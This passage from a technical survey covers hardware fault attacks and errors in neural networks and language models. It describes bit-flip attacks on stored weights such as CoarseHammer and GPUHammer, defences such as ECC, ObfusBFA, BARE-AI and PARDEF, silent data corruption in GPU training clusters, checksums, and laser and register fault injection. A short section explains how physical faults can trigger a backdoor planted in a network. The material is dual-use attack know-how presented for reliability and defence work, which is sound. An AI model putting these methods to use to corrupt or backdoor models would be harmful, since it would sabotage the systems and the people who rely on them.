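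Lin and colleagues did not search for a sensitive weight in this attack. They moved the model to a random position in memory before each of 50 attempts, so that the same faulty cell hit a different weight each time, and reported the most harmful attempt. One of the two exponent flips removed over 99% of the original accuracy on average after eight attempts. For 16-bit floating-point weights, then, which bit flipped mattered much more than which weight it was in.

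The attacker also has to run programs on the same card as the victim, with both users' data in the same part of its memory and ECC switched off. Nvidia's option to divide a card's memory between customers prevents this attack, as does its confidential computing mode, which gives a whole card to one customer.

### How much does the attacker have to know?

Progressive bit search requires the network's architecture, all its weights and a batch of test data. The 2023 survey calls this the full-knowledge model and also describes attackers who lack some or nearly all of this information. Full knowledge is realistic when the operator runs a popular open model, because anyone can download the same weights. It is less realistic for a model that a company has fine-tuned privately, where a list of bits calculated from the public version may be out of date.

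Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, show that keeping weights secret gives little protection. Their attack, CoarseHammer, requires knowing only the architecture. It relies on quantized networks storing some numbers in more than 8 bits. Image classifiers usually keep their biases as 32-bit integers, and language models keep the weights of their normalisation layers, which rescale activations, at high precision. There are few of these numbers, so the extra precision takes little memory.

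Flipping bit k of such a bias changes it by s × 2ᵏ, where s is the bias's scale. In a 32-bit bias, k can be 30 or more, compared with at most 7 in an 8-bit weight. The network also adds the bias to every output of its channel, so flipping one high bit can push the whole channel to its limit on every input.

Abumandour and colleagues flipped random single bits in six classifiers and measured the squared change in the class scores. It was 65 to 12,000 times larger for a typical group of biases than for a typical group of 8-bit weights, so the scores themselves moved roughly 8 to 110 times as far. In ResNet-18, the median flip in the high-precision numbers lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points, while the median flip in the quantized weights didn't lower it at all. The 8-bit weights hold between 90.3% and 99.8% of the parameter bits, so a uniform random campaign puts nearly all its injections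 there and makes the network look much safer than it is.

CoarseHammer therefore accepts a flip anywhere in these small groups instead of looking for a particular bit. When the researchers could place flips freely, at least 81.5% of runs on each of ten models, including four language models, reduced the model to chance accuracy. The median successful run took at most 24 flips.

An attack that can use any bit in the targeted groups also depends less on how many memory cells can flip. In a module where only 0.01 bits per million can flip, one gibibyte contains about 86 vulnerable cells. A memory page has 32,768 bit positions, so the chance of finding a vulnerable cell for one exact position is about 86 / 32,768, or 0.26%. The chance of finding one for any bit in the targeted groups is between 94.8% and 100%. In simulations of such memory, CoarseHammer succeeded in up to 84% of runs, while progressive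 bit search, DeepHammer and one other attack never succeeded.

The comparison covers memory with up to 10 vulnerable bits per million. Earlier measurements on 40 DDR4 modules found a median of 33 per million. At that rate, one gibibyte contains on average eight or nine vulnerable cells for each bit position in a page. Attacks that need exact bits are then much more likely to succeed, so CoarseHammer's advantage may be smaller on a typical module.

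The researchers also ran the attack on a real computer with an Intel processor. The four language models fell to a median of 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where random guessing also scores about 25%. Four of the six classifiers ended near chance accuracy, and ResNet-50 fell from 96% to 21%. In a separate test, the victim kept fine-tuning its classifiers during the attack. Four of the six always fell to chance accuracy, but the attack could use up to 200 bit flips over the 50 rounds of training, far more than in the tests without fine-tuning.

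### Does ECC stop a searched attack?

ECC corrects the single-bit flips that Lin and colleagues produced. On their A6000, it took up 6.5% of the memory, reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12% and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%, which is a modest overhead for a shared card.

ECC may no longer be enough, though. *GPUThor* (2026) reports up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier attacks on graphics cards, and concludes that ECC is an insecure defence there. Typical ECC is reliable only up to two flips in a word. When a whole card has eight flips, two are unlikely to share a word, but when it has many thousands, some words may contain three or more.

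ECC is still worth enabling on shared cards because it stops weaker attacks and most accidental flips. It can also alert the operator, since an attack that produces many flips should cause a burst of corrected or reported errors before a corrupted weight gets past ECC. But enabling ECC doesn't justify leaving flips chosen by an attacker out of a security assessment.

### Protections and the attackers they assume

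Abumandour and colleagues tested two existing defences against CoarseHammer. The first, limiting the range of activations, made no difference because int8 inference already limits them to nearly the same range. Hong and colleagues had good results with activation limits, but they were protecting floating-point networks. The second defence, DeepDyve, compares the network's answers with those of a second model. It flagged more than 96% of inputs after the attack but couldn't restore the right answers, so the operator would still need a clean copy of the weights.

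In *ObfusBFA*, Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025) try to make an attack that searches for the most damaging bits no better than one that flips bits at random. Their software searches for the vulnerable bits, then inserts a random number of dummy operations before the layers or instructions that contain them. These operations shift the vulnerable bits to new addresses without affecting the network's answers. The attacker may know the original weights, the training data and how the defence works, but not the random numbers or the altered copy. Yan and colleagues report that the method greatly reduced the success of six attacks, some of which flip bits in program code.

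ObfusBFA assumes that random flips are nearly harmless. That assumption is reasonable for most 8-bit weights, but GPUHammer flipped bits in randomly chosen 16-bit weights and ruined five classifiers within a few attempts. Shifting addresses also helps less against CoarseHammer, which can use any bit of a small group of numbers. A tester should therefore try ObfusBFA against both attacks before relying on it.

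BARE-AI, from Rahaman and colleagues, looks for the effects of corrupted weights on each layer's activations. Counters inside the accelerator record statistics such as the share of zeros and how evenly the values are spread, and a small classifier on the chip compares these statistics with normal behaviour. The design assumes that the attacker can flip weight bits at random or choose them by gradient or magnitude, and may adapt to the defence, but cannot tamper with the monitors.

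Detection accuracy reached 98% for vision models and ranged from 74% to 95% for language models. Even 98% may not be enough for a busy service, because if 2% of a million checks on an intact model are wrong, the operator gets 20,000 false alarms. The researchers estimate that detection adds under 3% to energy use, under 4% to chip area and about 10% to inference time, based on a circuit design rather than a manufactured chip.

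To repair the damage, BARE-AI calculates how unusual each weight is within its layer:

z = (w − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the clean weights. The system moves weights with extreme values back towards the normal range. This restored image classifiers almost completely but language models only partly. The formula suggests that the repair would not correct sign flips in a layer with a mean near zero, because a sign flip there barely changes a weight's distance from the mean. Reloading a clean copy of the weights avoids this problem.

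In *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks*, Duan, Bai and Yang (2026) describe PARDEF, a system that protects the model file before the software loads it. PARDEF uses a secret key to reorder and rescale the network's channels without changing its outputs, and adds error-correcting redundancy to the weights. They assume the attacker can read and alter the protected file but doesn't have the key. PARDEF doesn't cover bit flips that occur in memory after loading, so it doesn't replace ECC or runtime checks.

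| Protection | Attacks in the tests | Attacker assumed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on activations | CoarseHammer on six int8 classifiers | Knows the architecture but not the weights | No effect |
| DeepDyve | CoarseHammer | Knows the architecture but not the weights | Flags over 96% of inputs, can't restore answers |
| ObfusBFA | Six attacks on weights or program code | Knows the original model and the defence, but not the random numbers | Much lower attack success |
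| BARE-AI | Random, targeted, adaptive and magnitude-based flips | Can flip weight bits but not disturb the monitors | Up to 98% detection accuracy for vision models, 74–95% for language models |
| PARDEF | Few large, many small, or structured changes to weights | Can read and alter the stored file, but lacks the key | Lower attack success than earlier defences |

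## Injecting faults into the results of computations

When a multiplier or adder makes a mistake, the stored weights stay correct but a wrong number goes on to the next layer. Testers imitate this by letting the layer compute normally and then changing one of its results before the network uses it. PyTorchFI and TensorFI do this inside the PyTorch and TensorFlow frameworks. The procedure looks roughly like this:

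```
clean = run(network, x)
repeat many times:
    layer, i, bit = choose_at_random()
    hook = after(layer):  y[i] = flip(y[i], bit)
    faulty = run(network, x)
    record whether top_class(faulty) differs from top_class(clean)
    remove(hook)
```

The hook runs each time the layer finishes and changes element i of its output y. The tester doesn't have to restore anything, because the next run recomputes y. A language model runs every layer again for each new token, so to simulate a single error, the hook should act once and then switch itself off. Otherwise it simulates a lasting defect.

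The effect of a fault depends on whether it is injected into a product, a sum or an activation. Suppose a ReLU neuron has the products 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 and a bias of 0.1, which add up to 0.6. Flipping the sign of the first product changes the sum to −0.4, and flipping the sign of the sum changes it to −0.6. ReLU outputs 0 in both cases. But if the tester flips the sign after ReLU, the next layer receives −0.6, a value that ReLU never produces. This last injection models a bit flip in the memory that holds the activation reasonably well, but it is a poor model of a mistake in the multiplier.

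Frameworks usually compute all the products and sums of a layer in one call, so a hook can't access a single product. It can instead add the fault's effect to the sum before ReLU. If a product should be p and the faulty circuit returns p′, that effect is p′ − p.

When a network has 8-bit weights, the hardware adds up their products in 32-bit integers. *ReaLM* flipped bits in these sums. Flipping bit 30 changes a sum by about a billion. Converting the result back to 8 bits caps the error at the largest 8-bit value, but the error has no cap if the result stays in floating point.

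### What a changed activation leaves out

One changed activation is a reasonable model of a brief error in one sum, but a defective circuit corrupts more results because the chip uses it repeatedly. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined a faulty graphics processor (GPU) from a ByteDance training cluster. They had it compute a matrix of 768 × 2,048 numbers and compared the result with the correct one. The errors were mostly groups of four neighbouring wrong numbers that recurred at fixed intervals in both directions. All of them came from the matrix unit of a single execution unit. The ordinary arithmetic circuits in that execution unit gave correct answers for the same inputs.

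A tester who knows which unit computes each output can imitate this defect by corrupting every output that the faulty unit computes. Corrupting the same number of randomly chosen outputs would not reproduce the pattern.

Lei and colleagues repeated one faulty multiplication 920,000 times on a GPU. The GPU usually gave the correct result, −8.58 × 10²⁰. Its errors took only three forms: a value near zero, a large value with the opposite sign, and infinity. These errors don't look like single bit flips either, but they fit the gate-level simulation by Tung and colleagues, in which about half of the corrupted outputs became zero.

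Changing activations also can't produce wrong addresses. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two such failures, also at ByteDance, in models that send each token to a few specialised sub-networks. In one, a corrupted operation in the code that assigns the tokens produced data blocks of mismatched sizes. In the other, a remainder calculation returned a token number outside the vocabulary, which caused an illegal memory read. Both runs crashed some way past the faulty operation, at a correct line of code. A campaign that changes only activations will therefore produce too few crashes.

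### Arithmetic path and buffers

*Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known measurements. It separates faults in an accelerator's arithmetic path from faults in its buffers, the small on-chip memories that hold values for reuse. A wrong value in a buffer can enter many calculations, while one in a latch, a storage cell between two arithmetic circuits, enters only one.

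Li and colleagues simulated four image classifiers and matched each line of the simulator's code to a hardware component. They flipped one bit per run, with 3,000 runs for each latch or buffer type, and counted a silent data corruption (SDC) when the top class changed. They left out control circuits, main memory and the host processor.

The number format made the largest difference. In AlexNet, 7.19% of arithmetic faults changed the answer with a 32-bit fixed-point format that has 21 integer bits, compared with 0.38% with 32-bit floating point and about 0.03% with a 32-bit fixed-point format that has only 5 integer bits. The first fixed-point format can represent values up to about two million, and the second only up to 32. AlexNet's activations seldom exceed a few hundred, so the extra range mainly allows faults to cause larger errors.

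The table gives the failure rate of the arithmetic path in FIT, the number of failures per billion hours of operation.

| Number format | ConvNet | AlexNet | CaffeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 1.76 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.91 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| 32-bit fixed point, 21 integer bits | 2.45 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| 32-bit fixed point, 5 integer bits | 1.73 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
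| 16-bit fixed point, 5 integer bits | 0.84 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

ConvNet does worst in every format. It has only five layers and ten classes, so an error passes through few steps that could remove it.

Steps such as ReLU and pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small area) remove most errors in the larger networks. In AlexNet, they erased more than 80% of the faults before the last layer, and only about 5.5% of the faults that got through changed the top class. Faults in the first two layers of AlexNet and CaffeNet rarely changed the answer. Both networks normalise the results of those layers by comparing each value with its neighbours, which shrinks a huge wrong value. Faults in the fully connected layers at the end changed the answer more often. NiN has no normalisation or fully connected layers, and the share of faults that changed its answer hardly varied with depth.

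Li and colleagues studied buffer faults by modelling Eyeriss, an accelerator that keeps weights, image data and partial sums close to its arithmetic circuits. The next table compares its failure rates, in FIT, for the 16-bit fixed-point format.

| Place of the fault | ConvNet | AlexNet | CaffeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic path | 0.84 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Shared buffer for the whole chip | 87.47 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
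| Local weight memories | 62.74 | 3.00 | 2.71 | 3.90 |
| Local image registers | 3.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Local partial-sum registers | 2.82 | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

In NiN, the weight memories fail almost a thousand times as often as the arithmetic path, because they hold far more bits and the accelerator uses each stored weight many times, while a partial sum enters only the next addition. For planning, a flip in a local weight memory can be treated as a short-lived parameter fault.

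These rates are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. They come from scaling a 65-nanometre chip down to 16 nanometres, and using the memory sizes listed in the paper would make the rates for the local memories eight times higher. ConvNet's buffer results also look unusual. About 70% of flips in its shared buffer changed the answer, although only 6 of the 16 bits hold the sign and the integer part, so many flips in the fraction must also have changed it.

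Li and colleagues compare the rates with a limit of 10 FIT, which they take from the safety standard ISO 26262. The limit applies to a car's entire chip, and the accelerator is only a small part of that chip. ConvNet far exceeds the limit without protection, and the weight memories of the other three networks use up about a third of it.

### Eight years later

Li, Hari and colleagues looked back on this work in 2025 in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*. They list PyTorchFI and TensorFI among the tools that followed it, and collect error rates from later studies. When researchers corrupted one neuron's output in networks including the classifiers ResNet50 and VGG19 and two that steer cars, between 0.09% and 1.04% of the faults changed the final output. The overall rate has therefore stayed low in newer image networks, but these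 figures can't be used to rank the networks because the studies used different number formats and fault models.

Later work also supports the finding that large values cause most of the harm. Reagen and colleagues and Hong and colleagues found the same for stored weights. BinFI, a tool from some of the same researchers, uses this finding to make testing more efficient. It assumes that if flipping one bit changes the answer, flipping a higher bit will too, so it can find the lowest harmful bit by repeatedly halving the search range. According to Li and colleagues, it found 99.56% of the safety-critical bits with much less computation than random injection.

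The advice to add normalisation layers has not carried over to language models.

### Which parts of a language model tolerate errors

*ReaLM* tested two language models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B, with 8-bit inputs to each matrix product. To compare the models' components, the researchers flipped bit 30 of the 32-bit results at various error rates. These flips simulated the timing errors of a chip running at low voltage.

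Two components in each model were much more sensitive than the rest. One combines the results of the attention step, in which the model relates tokens to each other. The other is the last matrix product in each block of layers. A normalisation step follows both and spreads the error.

For example, the values 1, −1, 1 and −1 have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so normalisation leaves them unchanged. If a fault turns the first value into 101, the mean becomes 25 and the standard deviation about 44. After normalisation, the values are 1.73, −0.59, −0.55 and −0.59. The three correct values were clearly different before the fault but are now almost equal. The normalisation in AlexNet used only a few neighbouring values, while a language model normalises across the whole list, which often contains thousands of numbers.

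The tolerant components include those that compute the queries, keys and values for attention. They withstood a few huge errors or many tiny ones, but a moderate number of medium-sized errors did serious harm. The sensitive components withstood only tiny errors. Testing at a single error size can therefore give the wrong impression of either kind of component.

Errors did more damage while the model was processing the prompt than while it was generating the answer. Errors in the prompt's part of the key-value cache affect every later token. Earlier layers were somewhat more vulnerable than later ones, the reverse of the pattern in AlexNet.

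These results describe average performance at raised error rates in two fairly small, older models. They are useful for deciding which matrix products to protect first, but they don't give the chance that a single error spoils a particular answer.

### Faulty processors in training clusters

Silent arithmetic errors occur in practice. Lei and colleagues ran a detector called Aegis on ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU hours. It confirmed 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three showed up as a visible failure, such as an unexpected NaN, and the training software raised no alarm in the other 15.

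That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU hours, or about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. Zheng and colleagues cite figures from Meta that give a similar rate. Meta had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs and attributed about 1.4% of the failures to silent corruption, or one per 3.2 million GPU hours. The true rate at ByteDance was probably higher than the detected rate, because Aegis checked only a sample of the matrix products. Detected incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to 5 in the second, as the operators removed the bad GPUs.

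All the incidents that Aegis detected recurred on the same devices, so none seemed to be caused by a stray cosmic ray. But the errors were erratic. The researchers trained a small language model 50 times on one faulty GPU with identical settings, and the result differed only once. Of eight faulty machines they studied more closely, seven made computational errors and one had a memory fault. The manufacturer's diagnostic tests, which take hours, found two of the eight.

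The memory fault was a single flipped bit that ECC didn't report. Zheng and colleagues, writing about the same company's clusters, say that memory with ECC was not a source of silent corruption there. The evidence still points mainly to faults in arithmetic, but memory can apparently corrupt data silently even with ECC.

Zheng and colleagues analysed 23 defective GPUs. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in testing before deployment, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. Once a GPU started making errors, it usually made more over time. Passing a test when new is therefore weak evidence that a GPU will still be free of faults a year later.

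### How a brief error becomes a lasting one

A wrong activation disappears when an inference run ends, but during training even one can alter the stored weights, because the weight updates depend on the activations. Each training step subtracts η × g from a weight w, where η is the step size and g is the weight's gradient.

Large training jobs split the data between many GPUs and average their gradients. Suppose the weight w is 0.5, the learning rate η is 0.1 and each of 1,000 GPUs should compute a gradient of 0.2, which would make the new weight 0.48. If an arithmetic error makes one GPU's gradient 2,000 instead, the average rises to 2.2 and the new weight is 0.28. Every GPU now stores 0.28, so the next step starts from the wrong weight even if it is free of errors. ECC can't detect this kind of error.

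Later training may correct a corrupted weight, or the error may grow. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) injected intermittent faults into GPU matrix-multiply instructions during the training of a language model. They report that silent corruption can look like harmless numerical noise, but can also corrupt gradients badly enough to make the loss jump or training diverge or stall.

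The timing of the fault also seems to matter. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, a study on real faulty hardware, found that the damage depended strongly on how stable the training was when the fault occurred. A tester should therefore inject the same fault at several stages of training. It also helps to measure the effect over different spans, because a wrong activation that hardly changes one update may still leave the model with noticeably different weights after thousands of updates. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* compared faulty machines with healthy ones over one part of the network, one weight update and a whole period of training.

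Wrong weights also get into checkpoints, the copies of the model that a training job saves so it can resume after a failure. Zheng and colleagues describe ten runs from the same checkpoint, six of which had sudden jumps in the loss at different steps. They estimate that a fault that becomes visible in only 0.01% of steps can corrupt ten or more checkpoints before it shows. The operator then has to return to one saved before the first error, which may be much older than the latest checkpoint.

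### Physical faults in feature maps

The experiments so far either changed numbers in software or observed hardware that was already defective. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) used electromagnetic pulses and voltage glitches to disturb a common microcontroller while it classified images. They showed that repeatable changes to a feature map (a layer's array of activations) could activate a backdoor already planted in the network.

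This attack needs physical access and a network that someone has tampered with beforehand, so we can learn little from it about accidental faults. It does show that a physical fault can change an activation in a predictable way, an effect that random bit flips in software don't represent. Most backdoor defences search the input for a suspicious pattern, but in this attack the input is clean. Hommes and colleagues could extend existing detection methods to cover their attack, but only with strong assumptions about which fault to expect.

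Less precise faults are enough to cause wrong answers. Hommes and colleagues cite an experiment on Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a plug-in accelerator, in which 21% of the electromagnetic injections succeeded even though the attackers treated the device as a black box. The studies they review differ on which layers are most vulnerable. In one, faults in early layers caused more wrong answers, while in another, based on simulation, the fully connected layers were the most vulnerable.

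### Range checks on activations

Since the most harmful errors are usually very large, software can look for activations outside their normal range. In 2017 Li and colleagues ran each network on representative inputs, recorded the smallest and largest activation in every layer, widened that range by 10%, and flagged any value outside it. A single range for the whole network would miss many errors because the ranges differ a lot between layers. AlexNet's first layer produced values from about −692 to 663, while its last layer produced values from about −6 to 16.

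The detector caught 92.5% of the faults that changed an answer. With 32-bit floating point, it cut the failure rate of the simulated accelerator from 8.55 to 0.35 FIT. Li and colleagues also report a precision of 90.21%, but they use an unusual definition, under which this means that the detector flagged harmless faults in 9.79% of all injections. If 2% of faults change the answer, about five out of six alarms are for harmless faults. That is acceptable if the system responds to an alarm by running the image again, but not if it responds by stopping a car.

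Ranger, a later method, moves an out-of-range value back into the normal range and lets the network continue. It made eight networks 3 to 50 times more resilient without reducing their accuracy. Hong and colleagues limit activations in much the same way to protect against corrupted weights.

Range checks can't detect a wrong value that falls within the expected range. They add little in number formats that already have a narrow range, so Li and colleagues left those formats out of the evaluation. A chip designer can instead strengthen the latches that hold the most sensitive bits. Li and colleagues estimated that combining three hardened latch designs reduced the latch failure rate a hundredfold and increased latch area by about 20% to 25%.

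### Checksums on matrix products

A checksum can also catch errors of ordinary size. It uses the fact that there are two ways to obtain the row sums of a matrix product AB. One is to multiply the matrices and add up each row of the result. The other is to add up the rows of B first and multiply A by those sums:

(AB)1 = A(B1)

The 1 stands for a column of ones, and multiplying by it adds up each row. For example:

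- A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), with the sums 41 and 93.
- The rows of B add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying A by these gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93, so the two results agree.

Suppose a bit flip turns the 50 into 34. The check finds that the second row of the product adds up to 77 instead of 93, and the second column to 56 instead of 72. The error must be where that row and column cross, and because both sums are 16 too low, adding 16 to the 34 restores the 50.

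The check adds little computation because its work grows more slowly with matrix size than the multiplication does. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the row check takes about 17 million, plus some additions. In practice, moving the data and confirming suspected errors take more time than this arithmetic. Lei and colleagues measured a slowdown of at most 2.1% with row checks and 2.6% with row and column checks, including their other detection methods. In production they checked only a sample of the matrix products and kept the total slowdown to 0.86%. A hardware version in *ReaLM* needs 1.42% more circuit area and 1.79% more power.

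The two sums differ even without a fault because training software commonly stores results in BF16, which rounds them to two or three significant decimal digits. A low alarm threshold therefore causes constant false alarms, while a high one misses real errors. Modern GPUs add up the products in 32-bit floating point before rounding the result, so Lei and colleagues take their sums before the rounding. In their injection tests, errors had to be about 10,000 times as large for sums taken after rounding to detect them comparably well. None of the incidents in production could be located from the sums taken after rounding.

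A checksum verifies the multiplication but not its inputs. If a weight in B is already wrong when the check begins, both calculations use the wrong weight and their results match. Two errors in the same row can also cancel out. Checksums also don't cover the large share of a network's work that is not matrix multiplication. In ByteDance's clusters, checksums and related warnings detected only 6 of the 18 incidents. The other 12 were found by comparing activations, which training software often computes twice to save memory. The two results should match bit for bit, and comparing them also covers operations such as normalisation.

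When a check finds errors, the *ReaLM* design ignores small ones and repeats the calculation only if it has counted too many large ones. For one component of OPT-1.3B at reduced voltage, this kept the rise in perplexity to 0.29, compared with 18.54 without protection, and used 23% less energy than earlier methods. The thresholds come from average benchmark scores, so they are better suited to a service that can tolerate an occasional bad answer than to a safety function. The design also doesn't cover a model that generates text for one user at a time, because accelerators typically send that work to separate vector circuits without these checks.

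## Injecting faults into instructions and program code

A network's calculation can go wrong in three ways even if its inputs and weights are intact. The processor can execute an instruction incorrectly once, for example by skipping it. A register that the instruction uses can hold a wrong value. The stored code can also change, so the processor executes a wrong instruction every time it reaches that point.

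For example, a ReLU neuron might have weights 0.25 and 0.75, a bias of −0.5 and the inputs 2 and 1. The program starts with the bias and adds one product at a time, so the sum is −0.5 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 0.75. The three faults affect it differently:

- If the processor skips the last addition, the sum is 0. The next neuron is correct again.
- If a register holds a wrong address and the program reads the weight 0.75 twice, the sum is −0.5 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 1.75. The error lasts until the program writes a new value to the register, which may be one instruction later or after a whole loop.
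- If a flipped bit in memory turns the addition into a subtraction, the sum is −0.5 − 0.5 − 0.75 = −1.75, and ReLU outputs 0. Every neuron that uses this code is at risk until somebody reloads the program.

### Skipping one instruction with a laser

In *DeepLaser*, Breier and colleagues fired a laser at an ATmega328P, the 8-bit microcontroller on the Arduino Uno board, while it ran a network with 12 hidden neurons. The program raised the voltage on one pin when it entered an activation function, so the researchers knew when to fire. The chip takes 62.5 nanoseconds per instruction, and some activation functions took more than 2,000 instructions. The researchers fired one pulse per execution of the function, changing the timing until they had targeted every instruction. When the network gave a wrong answer, they matched the timing of the pulse to the compiled code to find the instruction responsible.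 Only an area of about 50 × 70 micrometres, or 0.04% of the chip, responded to the laser.

In the ReLU code, the fault skipped the jump over the lines that set the output to 0, so the neuron output 0 even when its sum was positive.

The sigmoid function is y = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). To calculate it, the program first reverses the sign of x, and the laser made the processor skip this step. The faulty output is therefore

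y′ = 1 / (1 + e^x)

Multiplying the top and bottom by e^(−x) gives

y′ = e^(−x) / (1 + e^(−x)) = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) = 1 − y

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is y = 2 / (1 + e^(−2x)) − 1. Skipping the same step changes −2x to 2x, and the sigmoid result then shows what happens to the fraction:

y′ = 2 / (1 + e^(2x)) − 1 = 2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))) − 1 = 1 − 2 / (1 + e^(−2x)) = −y

A fault that reverses the sign of the input changes the sigmoid output from 0.88 to 0.12 for an input of 2, and the tanh output from 0.76 to −0.76 for an input of 1. An input of 0 masks the fault in both functions because reversing its sign has no effect.

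The researchers also attacked softmax, which turns the output layer's scores into probabilities. The network then produced either no output or invalid values, and they couldn't determine what the fault had done. This is weak evidence that softmax resists attack, since it comes from one program on one chip. But software can easily detect a missing or invalid output.

### How many skips change the answer?

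One wrong neuron in a larger network seldom changes the answer. Breier and colleagues simulated networks that read handwritten digits, with 15 to 80 neurons in the last hidden layer, and applied the three faults to randomly chosen neurons there. For a success rate above 50%, the attacker had to fault at least half of the layer's neurons if they used sigmoid or tanh, and at least three quarters if they used ReLU. One likely reason is that many ReLU neurons already output 0, so the fault doesn't change them. The fault changes a positive ReLU output y by y, while reversing the sign of a tanh output y changes it by 2y.

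In a layer of 80 neurons, the attacker therefore needs 40 to 60 skips during a single inference. The physical experiment showed only that one skip per function works. In their overview of fault attacks, Liu and colleagues list success rates of 1.4% for clock and voltage glitches, about 2% for electromagnetic pulses and nearly 100% for lasers. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from separate experiments on different chips, but at 2% per attempt, the chance of three successful skips in a row is 1 in 125,000. The simulation is therefore a reasonable model of a laser attack but a poor model of a cheap voltage glitch.

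Skipping a single instruction elsewhere in the program might do more damage. For instance, if the processor skips the jump at the end of the loop over neurons, the program leaves the loop early and never calculates the remaining neurons' outputs. Breier and colleagues targeted only the activation functions, so their results don't cover this case.

Liu and colleagues describe later laser experiments, from 2020, that replaced instructions in a controlled way instead of just skipping them, and got around existing countermeasures. A test that only skips instructions may therefore underestimate what an attacker with a laser can do.

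### Corrupting a register on a graphics processor

A tester can corrupt registers without any special equipment. NVBitFI inserts extra code into a compiled program for an Nvidia GPU. As *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* describes it, a campaign works like this:

1. Run the model without a fault and record which instructions the GPU executes.
2. Choose one of those executions at random, then a register it reads and a bit in that register.
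3. Run the model again and flip the bit when the program reaches that point.
4. Compare the output with the fault-free output, or record the crash.

The researchers used an Nvidia A100 to test two language models each from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. They counted a run as silent data corruption (SDC) if at least one token differed from the fault-free output, and as a detected unrecoverable error (DUE) if the program crashed.

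With one fault per run, 21.7% of the runs were abnormal on average, meaning that they ended in an SDC or a DUE. With eight faults, 85.6% were. The researchers call this a severe degradation, but it is almost exactly what eight independent faults should produce:

1 − (1 − 0.217)⁸ = 0.859

The faults therefore don't seem to make each other worse. A tester can probably estimate the overall effect of several faults from a campaign with one fault per run, which is easier to analyse.

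As the number of faults per run increased, crashes rose quickly, while silent errors rose slowly or levelled off, because a crash ends the run before a silent error can appear in the output text. A low rate of silent errors with many faults per run is therefore not evidence of safety.

### Crashes and silent errors

In another 3,000 runs per model, each with one fault, more than 90% of the crashes had an identifiable cause, usually an address outside the permitted memory, a misaligned address or an out-of-range register number.

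The researchers traced 200 silent errors back to individual instructions. Of these errors, 89% involved a wrong number and 11% a wrong address. If the 200 cases come from all 18,000 runs, about 1.1% of single faults caused a silent error, so most of the abnormal runs were crashes.

In one of the numerical errors, a bit flip changed a reciprocal in a register from about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷, and the next instructions multiplied other values by it. In one of the address errors, the flip changed the address at which the program was about to store a result, so the program wrote the correct result to the wrong place. Such a fault can cause two errors, because it overwrites one value and leaves an outdated value where the result belonged.

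Faults in integer instructions mostly caused crashes, since programs use these instructions to calculate addresses. Faults in floating-point instructions were more likely to cause silent errors and accounted for 59% of them. Protecting only the floating-point instructions would therefore leave about two in five silent errors.

The most vulnerable instructions were those for shifting bits, combining bits and calculating addresses, but they are rare in these models. The instructions for floating-point addition and matrix multiplication are common and were among the least vulnerable. The researchers used these differences to estimate a model's overall rate of abnormal runs:

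V ≈ p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + …

Here p is the share of executed instructions that belong to one type, and v is the share of faults in that type that cause an abnormal run. Suppose one type makes up 90% of the instructions and 15% of its faults cause an abnormal run, while a second type makes up the other 10% and 60% of its faults do. The estimate is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 19.5%, and the rarer type contributes almost a third of it. The estimate was within 24% of the measured rate for five of the six models and off by 29.3% for the sixth, and it was usually too high. That is accurate enough for comparing models but not for a safety case.

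### Why bit 30 causes most of the damage

The researchers also flipped chosen bits, running 500 trials at each bit position. The silent error rate was below 1% for bits 0 to 12 and between 0.3% and 1.15% for bits 16 to 28. At bit 30, it reached 23.4% in GPT-2 and 24.2% in Llama 3.2.

Bit 30 is the top exponent bit of a 32-bit floating-point number, so flipping it makes most small numbers enormous, as with the 0.2 above. Only about one random flip in 32 hits bit 30, but judging from the measured rates, those flips cause about half of the silent errors in GPT-2 and more than half in Llama 3.2. Flipping bit 31, the sign bit, did far less harm because later steps often masked the change.

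Registers can also hold two 16-bit numbers side by side. The top exponent bits of the upper and lower numbers are then bits 30 and 14, respectively. The study tested bits 12 and 16 but not 14, so it may have missed a second peak. A repeat of the experiment on a model with 16-bit numbers would need to include bit 14 to check for one.

Crashes depended much less on the bit position. About 17% of runs crashed when a low bit was flipped, and somewhat more when a middle bit was. Bit 0 was an exception among the low bits, at 26.4%, probably because many instructions can only read from aligned addresses (multiples of 2, 4 or more), and flipping bit 0 makes such an address odd.

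### Which part of the model, and which task?

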